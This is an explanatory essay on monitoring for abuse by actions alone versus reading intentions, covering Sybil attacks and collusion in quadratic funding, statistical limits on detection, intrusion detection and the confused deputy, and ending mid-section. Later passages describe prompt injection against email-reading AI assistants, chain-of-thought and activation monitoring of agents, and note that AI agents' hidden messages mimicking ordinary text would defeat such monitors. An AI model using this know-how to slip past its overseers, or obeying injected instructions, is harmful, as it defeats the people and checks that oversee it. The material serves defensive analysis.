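# Monitoring actions without reading intentions: privacy and the detection of Sybil attacks, collusion and faked contributions

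## What a monitor sees and what stays hidden from it

Grant funds, online markets, open-source projects and companies that run AI agents need a way to detect cheating by participants. A monitor is a person, program or AI system that examines participants' conduct and flags suspected abuse. An action-only monitor uses only an action record, which is a log of which account did what and when, without the reasons. An intent-reading monitor also uses evidence of participants' aims, such as private messages or interviews. If the participant is an AI agent (a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks for someone), that evidence can include the agent's written reasoning or the model's internal state.

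Monitoring only actions leaves people more privacy, but some abuse then looks exactly like honest conduct. Reading intentions may reveal some of that abuse. It also exposes the intentions of everyone else being monitored and introduces its own errors.

### A fund that matches donations

Suppose a fund tops up donations to public projects by quadratic funding, a rule that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed for such things as open-source software and news media. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. The donors have already supplied part of that money and the fund pays the rest, so for donations c₁ to cₙ

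match = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)² − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

One donor who gives 100 dollars attracts no match, because the square of √100 is 100. Twenty-five accounts that give 4 dollars each also give 100 dollars in total, but their square roots add up to 50, so the payout is 2,500 dollars and the fund adds 2,400. A drawing in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows the payout as a large square, which a single donation fills completely, while multiple donations appear as smaller squares inside it and the match is the remaining area.

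The rule is deliberately generous to small donors because, when many people each benefit a little from a project, each has a reason to leave the paying to others. Buterin and colleagues prove that, under textbook assumptions about self-interested donors, their rule brings funding to the level that maximises total benefit. The proof also assumes that the fund can verifiably tell one citizen from another. If it can't, a donor who splits d dollars evenly over n accounts attracts a match of (n − 1)d, so every extra account is worth another d dollars. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, work through the equivalent trick in voting systems that grant √w votes for w tokens. Spreading the tokens over n wallets multiplies the votes by √n, and on an open blockchain nobody can distinguish a fresh wallet from a new user.

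The 25 donations could have come about in very different ways. Twenty-five people who have never met may like the project and have sent what they could spare. The project's owner may have opened 25 accounts and donated 4 dollars through each, spending 100 dollars to collect 2,500. Or she may have promised 25 friends 10 dollars each if they would donate 4, so that each friend gains 6 dollars and she keeps 2,250. If she is careful about the timing and about how the money reaches the accounts, the fund's log has the same 25 lines in all three cases. It can be proved formally that no rule using only those lines can fund the project in the first case and refuse it in the other two.

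Gitcoin runs quadratic funding rounds for software built around the Ethereum blockchain. In *Dear Funders League MultiSig Key Holders* (2021), its team told the people who controlled the matching pool that algorithms had flagged 1,995 of more than 11,500 contributors for possible fraud. The team explained that donations that look like fraud are not always fraud, and that it had not had time to investigate so many. It recommended paying each project the larger of two matches, one calculated with the suspect donations and one without them, at an extra cost of about 33,000 dollars on a pool of 500,000.

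### Three abuses and what each one hides

The owner with 25 accounts is carrying out a Sybil attack, in which one party operates many accounts that pass for separate parties. Gitcoin's *Sybil Analysis*, a guide for people who run funding rounds, says the name comes from a woman called Sybil who was known for dissociative identity disorder. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* distinguishes an entity, the party itself, from an identity, the lasting representation through which others deal with it. A fund sees the identities but not which entity controls each one.

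The bribed friends are engaged in collusion, a secret agreement between separate parties to act together against the rules or interests of a system they take part in. Every account here has its own genuine owner, so a perfect identity check would pass all 25, and the fund cannot see who has agreed with whom.

Colluders can cheat the person bribing them, a weakness that a Sybil attack lacks. In an example from Buterin and colleagues, 100 colluders each put in 1,000 dollars and split about a million dollars, after the match is scaled down to a tenth to fit a limited budget. A member who secretly gives nothing but still takes an equal share ends up about 800 dollars better off than one who pays. The scheme therefore needs a way to check that members have paid. A public blockchain provides one, so the openness that helps a monitor also helps the briber. Gitcoin observed in 2021 that projects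 could promise tokens to their donors because anyone can see which addresses sent money.

A manufactured contribution is work, support or activity that someone produces so that it will be counted or trusted, not for its claimed value. On GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, users give a project a star to show interest or approval, and some stars are effectively for sale. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) links 18,617 projects and 301,000 accounts to suspected fake-star campaigns. Grant funds attract manufactured contributions too. One Gitcoin user set up a grant page that impersonated a real project and raised money until a community member noticed. Others spread small donations widely in the hope of an airdrop, a free handout of tokens to past participants. A monitor can't see whether a contribution has the origin, worth and purpose it claims.

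One scheme can fit more than one of these descriptions, and rule-writers do not always classify them the same way. Gitcoin's *Airdrop Farming* says that someone who donates from a single account in the hope of an airdrop is not committing a Sybil attack, but that an influencer who reimburses followers for donating would be. Collusion is a better word for the influencer's scheme, because the followers are separate people who have accepted a deal.

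Only some of the hidden facts are intentions. Who controls an account is a question about passwords, keys and people, and a good identity check can answer it without anyone asking why the person donates. The owner with 25 accounts may sincerely believe in her project, but she is still one person. An agreement exists partly in people's heads, but it usually leaves evidence outside them, such as a message or a payment. The origin of a piece of work is a historical fact, and an expert can often judge the work's worth by inspecting it. Purpose, however, is an intention. Much of what an action-only monitor misses therefore calls for better evidence about identity, dealings or quality, and a monitor that examined motives instead would, in those cases, be intruding on people to answer the wrong question.

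Rules about purpose are difficult to enforce, as Gitcoin found when it tried to stop projects from rewarding their donors. In *What is our Quid Pro Quo Policy?*, Gitcoin says people should donate out of genuine interest in a project's success, but concedes that mixed motives, and rewards that arrive after the donation, make this hard to police. The policy therefore prohibits specific acts. A project may not refund its own donors' transaction fees or hold an exclusive event for them, though it may thank everyone who took part in the round. This works tolerably well for open bribes but less well for hints. Gitcoin's *Bribery/Quid Pro Quo* describes a project that promised its donors nothing but made a point of mentioning that it would soon have a token. Gitcoin removes a project from matching when it has "smoking gun" evidence of an explicit bribe, and leaves hints to a community process.

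### Levels of access

The number of these facts a monitor can recover depends on what it is allowed to examine. The levels below are ordered from most external to most internal: actions, links between accounts, the content of messages, written reasoning, and the internal activations of an AI model.

The operator of a Gitcoin round sees donors' actions in a file with a row for each donation, which lists the voter, the project, the amount and a score for how likely the voter is to be a unique human. Gitcoin tells operators to be wary of uniform timing and amounts, and of donors who support a single project. These are sensible warning signs, but honest people often produce them too. A project that appeals to its users on a Tuesday evening will receive a burst of similar donations that evening, many from people who have never heard of the other projects.

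Such signs can considerably reduce a legitimate project's matching funds. In the forum thread under Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), a co-founder of the project Recon asked why it ranked only 28th by match when it ranked fifth by amount donated and thirteenth by number of donors. Nobody accused Recon of anything, and the operator replied that nine of its donations, worth about 150 dollars, had qualified for matching. Four of those, the operator said, came from people who gave to no other project, a pattern that the round's collusion-resistant formula discounts heavily.

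Bare actions are also less private than they look. Anyone who reads a list of a person's donations can see which causes that person supports. Patterns of behaviour can single people out even when names are removed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, and other work in which four points of time and place were enough to single out 95% of the people in mobile phone datasets.

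A monitor can also look for links between accounts, such as a shared source of money, a shared device, or the same set of favoured projects. These links are the most direct evidence of who controls which accounts. If all 25 accounts got their 4 dollars from one wallet, it is hard to believe that they belong to 25 strangers, though the wallet's owner might have been funding 25 real friends. But many honest people keep accounts separate for good reasons, such as asking about an illness under a pseudonym, and a monitor that links accounts undoes that separation for them too.

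A monitor no longer needs technical traces to connect two accounts if it has enough of what their owners wrote. Lermen and colleagues used large language models to match users of the discussion site Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles from the text of their posts, after removing direct identifiers. With the method set so that 99% of its claimed matches were right, it found 45.1% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of older methods. In a separate experiment, an AI agent with web search identified 226 of 338 users, at a cost of 1 to 4 dollars a profile. The people in these tests had all linked their real identities publicly, so they were probably easier targets than someone who is trying to hide.

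Message content can settle questions that links alone cannot, because a bribe may be recorded in writing. But a monitor that reads messages also sees everything else in them, including the affairs of people who wrote to a donor but had nothing to do with the fund. Redaction does not reliably hide who people are. Anthropic, an AI company, released partly redacted transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 who had talked about past research, and judged by hand that it had correctly named nine. Colluders can also make their arrangements somewhere the monitor does not read.

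Only AI agents offer a monitor written reasoning, called a chain of thought, which a model produces before it answers or acts. An agent that means to split a donation over 25 accounts might spell out the plan there. An agent with no such plan will write about whatever its user has entrusted to it. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented user profiles, with details such as age and health conditions, and told them to use placeholders for personal data when they reasoned. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning texts still contained at least one private detail. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports a similar result for confidential records about third parties. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. One model reproduced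 such records in up to 32% of its replies to questions that had nothing to do with personal data. Anyone who monitors the reasoning therefore reads this private information, even when the agent has done nothing wrong.

A monitor with even deeper access can read activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input instead of the text, and it might detect an aim that the written reasoning leaves out. Activations depend on everything the user typed, so an operator who stores them also stores traces of private material in a form that is hard to inspect. But deeper access does not necessarily do more harm to privacy, because a probe that passes on a single score and discards the rest may reveal less about an honest user than a clerk who reads her messages.

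### How often an alarm is right

Recall and the false-positive rate measure how well a monitor performs at any of these levels. Recall is the share of real cases of abuse that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. To judge how far to trust a particular alarm, the fund also needs to know the base rate, which is how common abuse is among the accounts.

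Suppose a fund has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive, and a monitor with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. The monitor flags 90 of the abusive accounts and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. Despite the monitor's high recall and low false-positive rate, 69% of the 288 flagged accounts are honest.

In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f,

share of flags that are right = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

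When abuse is rare, this formula's result depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Perfect recall would raise the 31% only to 34%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 82%.

Axelsson applied this point to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it must raise a false alarm on no more than about one innocent record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms are genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them. The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare.

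A further difficulty with real funds is that nobody knows the base rate. Gitcoin flagged about 17% of contributors in the 2021 round and, according to its *GR14 Governance Brief*, 16,073 out of 44,886 (36%) in a later round. Neither figure should be read as the share of donors who cheat. In the worked example, the monitor flags 2.9% of accounts when 1% are abusive. Someone who knew the recall and the false-positive rate could calculate the base rate, but measuring those requires a set of cases in which the truth is known. According to the brief, a large portion of the activity was airdrop farming, which Gitcoin does not consider a Sybil attack when one person does it from one account. Whether a flag was correct therefore also depends on which abuse the monitor was supposed to find.

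Measured recall is especially suspect because it can be calculated only from accounts known to be abusive, and the ones investigators have exposed tend to belong to careless people. In the 2021 round, Gitcoin deactivated a set of accounts whose owner had not tried to hide that they belonged together. If an owner spaced out her 25 donations and funded each account separately, her accounts would probably never enter the test set, so a monitor could catch 90% of the known cases and miss all of hers.

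## What can be proved about a monitor that sees only actions

Measured recall may be unreliable, but one limit on recall can be proved without measuring the monitor. The limit depends only on how differently honest and abusive participants act, so it applies to even the best monitor built from a given action record.

### The limit on any test

Honest conduct can produce different records. For example, twenty-five strangers might donate on one evening or over a month. P is the probability distribution over records under honest conduct, and Q is the distribution under abusive conduct. A test is defined by the set A of records it flags. Its false-positive rate is P(A), and its recall is Q(A).

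The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of records. Since A is one such set,

recall − false-positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

A monitor that flips a coin in doubtful cases does no better, because its gap is an average of the gaps of tests that use no randomness.

Suppose a fund logs only whether a project's donations arrived in a single burst, which happens with 10% of honest projects and 60% of abusive ones. The distance between the two distributions is then 0.5. A fund that flags every burst gets 60% recall with a 10% false-positive rate, and no other use of that log can widen the gap beyond 50 percentage points. As *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) explains, the overlap between two distributions is 1 minus their distance, here also 0.5. The share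 of abusive projects missed and the share of honest projects flagged must add up to at least this overlap, so the fund can trade one kind of error for the other but can't eliminate both.

If the project owner with 25 accounts perfectly copies the timing and amounts of a real crowd's donations, P and Q are the same distribution and the distance between them is zero. Every test then has a recall equal to its false-positive rate. With r = f, the formula for the share of flags that are right reduces to b, the base rate, so the flags are no better than choosing projects to investigate at random. The same argument covers hidden messages between AI agents if the messages have exactly the distribution of ordinary text. Perfect copying is hard because the owner has to know how honest donors behave, but a public blockchain gives her many examples to study.

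Better analysis of the same record does not raise the limit. Mohan's lecture notes on statistical testing, *Lecture 2* (2019), show that applying the same processing to two distributions never increases the distance between them, whether the processing is a summary score or an elaborate classifier. To exceed the limit for donation times and amounts, the fund has to collect other data, such as where each account got its money. A privacy technique can also lower the limit on purpose, as differential privacy does by adding random noise.

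A monitor can still raise reliable alarms when the distance is small. If 10% of abusive owners carelessly leave a trace that honest donors never leave, the distance may be only 0.1. A monitor that looks for that trace will miss the other 90% of abusive owners, but every alarm it raises will be correct.

### When it helps to watch for longer

One donation rarely reveals much, but a monitor can watch an account for months. Total variation distance is awkward to calculate for long records, so statisticians usually go through another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

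D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

This is the average, over what honest participants do, of the logarithm of how much likelier each action is under honest conduct than under abusive conduct. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It has the convenient property that it adds up over independent actions, so n actions of the same kind have n times the divergence of one. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit on the distance between the two n-action records:

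TV ≤ √(nD/2)

If the divergence is 0.0002 nats per action and the monitor sees 100 actions, the total divergence is 0.02. The square root of half of that is 0.1, so recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 10 percentage points. A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of honest accounts will therefore catch at most 12% of the abusive ones.

Mohan's comparison of a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability ½ + ε shows how small this difference is. The divergence is −½ log(1 − 4ε²), or about 2ε², which is 0.0002 when ε is 0.01. So the calculation fits a case where honest accounts make 50% of their donations before noon and abusive accounts make 51%. The table compares the proven limit for that case with the gap that the best possible test achieves. That test counts morning donations and flags accounts with too many.

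| Donations observed | Proven limit on the gap (percentage points) | Gap of the best test (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 68 |
| 40,000 | almost 100 | 95 |

The last two limits come from the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−nD)), because Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound once nD reaches 2. Longer observation helps because the difference in expected morning donations grows in proportion to n, while random variation in the count grows only with √n. The number of observations a monitor needs therefore grows as 1/ε², so an abuser who halves her giveaway habit makes the monitor wait four times as long.

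This can fail in several ways. If the divergence per action is zero, more actions add no evidence. If the actions are not independent, the monitor has less evidence than it seems to have, since a standing order that pays out 100 times reflects one decision. Nobody makes 40,000 donations from one account, and an abuser can spread her activity over many short-lived accounts. The monitor can pool their histories only if it already knows that the accounts belong together.

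An abuser can also become more careful as the monitor collects more data. Statisticians use this idea to prove that estimation problems are hard. *Uniform Statistical Convergence of Empirical Sinkhorn Potentials with Exponential and Polynomial Dependence* (2026) uses two biased coins whose biases move closer together as the sample grows. The total divergence never exceeds 1/16, so the distance stays below ¼ however large the sample is. An abuser can do the same by setting ε to 0.1/√n, which keeps Pinsker's limit at 10 points for any n.

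Even then, the longer the monitor watches, the closer to honest she has to be to stay undetected. With that choice of ε, she can make one extra morning donation in 100, ten in 10,000 and a hundred in a million. If each extra one is worth something to her, her total gain keeps rising, but the share of her activity that can be cheating falls from 1% to 0.01%.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

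A fund might write explicit rules instead of relying on statistics, and stop anyone who is about to break one. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules one program can enforce on another in this way. His monitor sees each step that the target program is about to take, and can respond only by halting the program. Firewalls and operating system access controls are monitors of this kind. The monitor has no information about what the target will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

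A monitor that sees only actions can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. First, whether a run of the program complies must depend on that run alone, because the monitor sees no others. Second, a partial run that breaks the rule must remain a violation however it continues, because the program might stop at that point and the monitor can't rely on later steps to correct it. Third, every violation must show up after a finite number of steps, or the monitor could never act on it. Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which roughly require that some specified bad thing never happens.

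Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor has to record only whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor halts it at the first attempt to send. The rule is attractive because it can be enforced without knowing the program's purpose, but for the same reason it treats a program that reads a list of fonts and then sends a harmless greeting like one that steals data. The rule also fails if the monitor overlooks some obscure way of sending messages.

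By contrast, no monitor of this kind can enforce a rule that a seller must eventually deliver what a customer has paid for. However long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver later, so the monitor can never identify a violation. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property, but the monitor still may not be able to enforce it. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program, so the violation happens anyway. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules outside Schneider's class, and a marketplace has this kind of power when it holds the customer's money until delivery.

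Gitcoin's ban on refunding donors' transaction fees is close to a safety property, because a refund is a definite act that Gitcoin can block if the payment goes through its own system. Gitcoin also wants people to donate out of genuine interest, but that is not a property of the action record, so it fails Schneider's first condition. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule about actions instead, and that rule will catch innocent people. Schneider notes that this always works in principle, because a rule that forbids every action enforces every other rule.

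Some rules about a system's behaviour can't be checked on a single run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives its name to rules that apply to the whole set of a system's possible runs. Its central examples concern whether secrets influence outputs. For example, a program might hold a secret bit and print 0, 1 or the secret, with nothing to determine which. It satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because it could print 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. A second program that always prints the secret breaks the rule. If the secret is 1 and a monitor sees the output 1, either program could have produced that run. Only a comparison of runs with different secrets can show that the second program's output always matches the secret.

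Another of their examples is a promise that a service will respond within one second on average over all its runs. One slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough, so nobody can judge a slow run by itself.

Rules against bribery often have the same structure. Suppose a fund wants to know whether a promise of 10 dollars caused someone to donate 4 dollars. The log shows that she donated, but not what she would have done without the promise. The fund can compare her with similar people who received no promise, but it has to know who received one and assume that the people are similar enough to compare. A larger log of donations doesn't identify who received a promise or justify that assumption.

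### Why behaviour does not fix goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observation can, on its own, reveal what someone is trying to achieve. The paper is about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the result applies equally to a monitor looking for bad intentions.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. A reward function gives a value to every action in every situation, and represents the agent's goals. A planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and represents how well or badly the agent pursues those goals. The observer sees only the combined result, called a policy, which specifies what the agent does in each situation. They assume that the observer already knows the entire policy and can predict every action. Even so, every reward function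 is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is.

Take a donor who gives 4 dollars to a project whenever she has the chance. At least three kinds of agent would do this.

| Agent | Value of giving | Value of not giving | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with a goal of giving | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest value |
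| Anti-rational, with the opposite goal | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest value |
| No goal | 0 | 0 | Gives, whatever the values are |

All three give 4 dollars every time. The same construction works for any policy if the first agent's reward function assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the second and third agents, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can construct each of the three explanations from the policy, so all three are about as simple as an explanation of that policy can be. Any explanation can also be reversed by flipping the sign of the goal and making the planner pursue the negative of whatever goal it receives. This adds almost nothing to the explanation's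 length, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's real goals from their exact opposite.

A realistic explanation of a human being is probably much longer, because it has to describe people's actual biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would then favour the contrived explanations over the true one, though this is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The proofs about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since a language designed for the purpose could make any explanation short.

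People nevertheless regularly work out each other's aims, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, assumptions that don't come from observation. Economists make one explicitly when they treat choices as evidence of preferences. A fund can likewise assume that donors would rather have money than lose it, which rules out the anti-rational agent.

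Assuming that people act rationally gives less protection than it seems to. People depart from rationality in systematic ways, and someone who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. A donor who opens a second account after losing her password may look like someone preparing to cheat, and a monitor built to assume competent planning will misclassify her with high confidence. Even a rational action can fit many goals. A stranger who likes a project and an owner who wants the matching funds can both be acting rationally when they send 4 dollars.

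Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Amin and Singh showing that an observer can distinguish goals like these by watching an agent that acts optimally across a sufficiently wide range of environments. Suppose a fund announces that one round's donors will receive no airdrop. If a donor who gave in every earlier round now stops, she was probably donating to get the tokens. But this inference assumes that she pursues her goals sensibly. An anti-rational agent with the opposite goals would stop too, and would match the rational one in every other situation the fund could devise. Varying the situation can therefore supplement assumptions about rationality but can't replace them.

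### Changing the situation

Unlike passive monitoring, the airdrop announcement changes what donors with different goals have reason to do. Goal recognition design is the study of how to make such changes systematically. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced it with the example of an airport that wants to know early whether a passenger is heading for a domestic or an international flight.

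Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the largest number of steps an agent can take before its goal becomes clear. More exactly, it is the length of the longest sequence of actions that could begin optimal paths to more than one goal. For example, suppose passengers in a small hall start at S and move one square at a time, up, down, left or right, towards gate L or gate R.

```
L  .  R
.  .  .
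.  S  .
```

The shortest path to either gate takes three moves, two up and one sideways. A passenger can move up twice to the square between the gates without revealing her choice, but her third move shows which gate she wants. The worst-case distinctiveness is therefore 2.

A barrier directly above S forces a passenger bound for L to go left first and then up twice, and a passenger bound for R to go right first. Both paths still take three moves, but the first move now reveals the goal, so the measure falls to 0. In Keren and colleagues' larger airport grid, one well-placed barrier reduces it from 4 to 0, again without lengthening anyone's shortest path.

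The barrier changes P and Q in the earlier limit. If all passengers in the open hall walk straight up at first, the distance between the two groups' records is zero for the first two moves, and no analysis of those records can tell the groups apart. With the barrier, the distance is 1 after a single move. A fund could try something similar by requiring all donors to join a video call at the same hour, which would be inconvenient for 25 people but much harder for one person with 25 accounts.

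The result depends on passengers taking the shortest path. If they will tolerate two extra moves, a passenger can hide her goal until her last move, even with the barrier. She can go right, up, left and up to the square between the gates, then reach either gate with her fifth move. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) reports the same weakness in the airport grid. With two extra moves allowed, the measure is 6 with or without the single barrier. Three barriers bring it back to 0.

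The airport may also miss a step that would give a passenger away if no sensor covers that square. In Keren and colleagues' example, an extra sensor beside the entrance solves this problem.

Their analysis mainly concerns agents that ignore the observer, but it also covers some that deliberately start toward another goal, within a limited budget for detours. A fraudster with a lot to gain may have a large budget. If two goals require the same actions from beginning to end, as when one owner perfectly imitates a crowd, a barrier helps only if it makes the imitation more expensive.

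Barriers also reduce the privacy of people whom nobody suspects. In the open airport hall, a passenger could walk four squares before anyone knew where she was going. After the redesign, every passenger's first step reveals her destination, even though the monitor still sees only actions.

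## What intrusion detection learned about misuse that looks permitted

A monitor's limits depend on the behavior of honest and abusive participants, which a real monitor has to learn. It usually has plenty of ordinary activity to learn from but few or no examples of the abuse it is meant to detect. Computer security specialists have worked under these conditions since the 1980s, trying to find intruders in the logs of shared computers.

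Misuse detection searches a log for known attack patterns, so it can't find an attack that nobody has described. Anomaly detection learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it, so it can catch new attacks, but only if they look unusual.

### Learning what is normal

Many intrusion detection systems follow a model that Dorothy Denning published in 1987. The computer writes an audit record whenever a user does something, such as logging in or opening a file. A monitor compares each record with a profile of that user's past behaviour, reports an anomaly if the two differ too much, and updates the profile. The model doesn't require anyone to know which weakness an intruder will exploit.

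A simple monitor might flag any day when the number of files an employee opens is more than four standard deviations from that employee's average. If the average is 40 and the standard deviation is 10, that means more than 80 files. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one day in 16 falls outside this range, whatever the distribution. With 1,000 employees, that still allows about 62 false alarms a day. The real number may be much lower, but people's work is irregular, and an accountant may open 200 files a day at the end of the tax year.

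In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues avoided some of this irregularity by profiling programs instead of people. They chose programs that run with full privileges, which can do the most damage and have a limited range of behaviour. Their log lists a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. It omits timing and the details of each call, such as the file's name, so it reveals little about the people whose mail or documents the program handles.

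To learn what is normal, the monitor notes which calls follow each call within a short window. Forrest and colleagues illustrate this with a run of eight calls:

```
open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
```

Here mmap maps a file into memory and getrlimit asks how much of a resource the program may use. If the monitor looks three places ahead, it learns this profile:

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
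|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Suppose a later run's fourth call is open instead of mmap. The monitor checks 18 pairs of calls and finds four not in the profile. For example, one open directly follows another, which never happened in the first run. The mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

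Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages, chosen to cover as many kinds of normal use as possible, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. Sendmail's behaviour was stable: with a window of six calls, the profile had only about 1,500 entries, and in the run they plotted, almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. It was also distinctive, since other common programs had mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32% against this profile.

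They then ran three known attacks on sendmail and one on a printing program. All four attacks succeeded and all four produced mismatches, at rates between 0.3% and 5.3% with a window of 11 calls. This was promising for such a crude record, but we can't infer from it how often the monitor would raise a false alarm. When a normal message produced a mismatch, the researchers added the new pattern to the profile, which guaranteed that their normal messages would score zero. They also set no threshold for an alarm. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, later collected normal behaviour from live use as well as from artificial tests.

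### Misuse by people with permission

Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss an intruder who used someone else's account, because the privileged programs would probably run as usual. They suggested profiling users to catch such cases. Profiling can help against a thief, whose habits probably differ from the account owner's, but much less against an insider whose misuse consists of the same actions as her job.

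A hospital clerk might open 60 patient records on a normal day. If one of them belongs to a neighbour she is curious about, the number of records she opened will still look normal. If she was already snooping when the monitoring system built a profile of her usual behaviour, that profile will include snooping as normal.

The hospital could learn more, without asking about her motives, by comparing the records she opened with the appointments she was handling. The neighbour's record would stand out unless the neighbour had an appointment. This check would also flag a clerk who clicked on the wrong name, so somebody would still have to talk to her, but about one record rather than 60. Not every trusted position allows such a comparison. The maintainer who hid a back door in the xz compression software had the job of changing that software, so making changes to it would not have stood out.

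Stolen credentials give an outsider the same advantage for a while. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In several intrusions the attackers stole API keys, codes that a program presents to show it may use a service. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Elsewhere they went from a single developer's access token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

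Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such thefts are. They do show why fast detection matters. A monitor that needs several days of odd behaviour before it raises an alarm is no use against a three-hour takeover. Restricting what one developer's token gives access to would help even if the monitor never detected the thief.

### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics about its own use in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that directory,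 including the company's billing records.

One customer named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources and had no way to indicate which one it was using. It used the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics. A monitor like Forrest and colleagues' would probably have missed the incident, since the compiler often opened output files and the log omits file names. Examining the compiler's aims would not have helped either, because it was putting the output where the customer asked, as it was built to do.

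Tymshare first let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer must give the compiler a capability for the output file. If she has no capability for the billing file, she can't pass one on, and the compiler's own capability covers only the statistics file. This remedy doesn't require anyone to judge the customer's intentions. Hardy had an interest in recommending capabilities, because he worked for a company whose operating system was built on them, but the argument doesn't depend on his word.

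AI agents have made the problem more pressing. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that a language model will read as part of its task. An AI assistant that can read and send email might open a stranger's message telling it to forward the company's invoices. If it complies, the log contains an email that an authorised assistant sent from its own account.

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats this as a version of Hardy's problem. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy" because they do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Training a model to prioritize its proper instructions may reduce the danger, but the model still has to tell them apart from other text.

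The NCSC therefore advises organisations to expect some attacks to succeed and plan for them. SecurityBrief UK reports that this includes controlling which internal systems an AI component can reach and which actions it can trigger. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the advice that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

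An intent-reading monitor might do better here than one that has only the email log, because the assistant could mention the stranger's message in its written reasoning. That would be useful mainly as evidence of where the instruction came from, since the assistant may have had no aim beyond being helpful.

### Harm in small pieces

A monitor that judges each action separately can approve every step of an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them.

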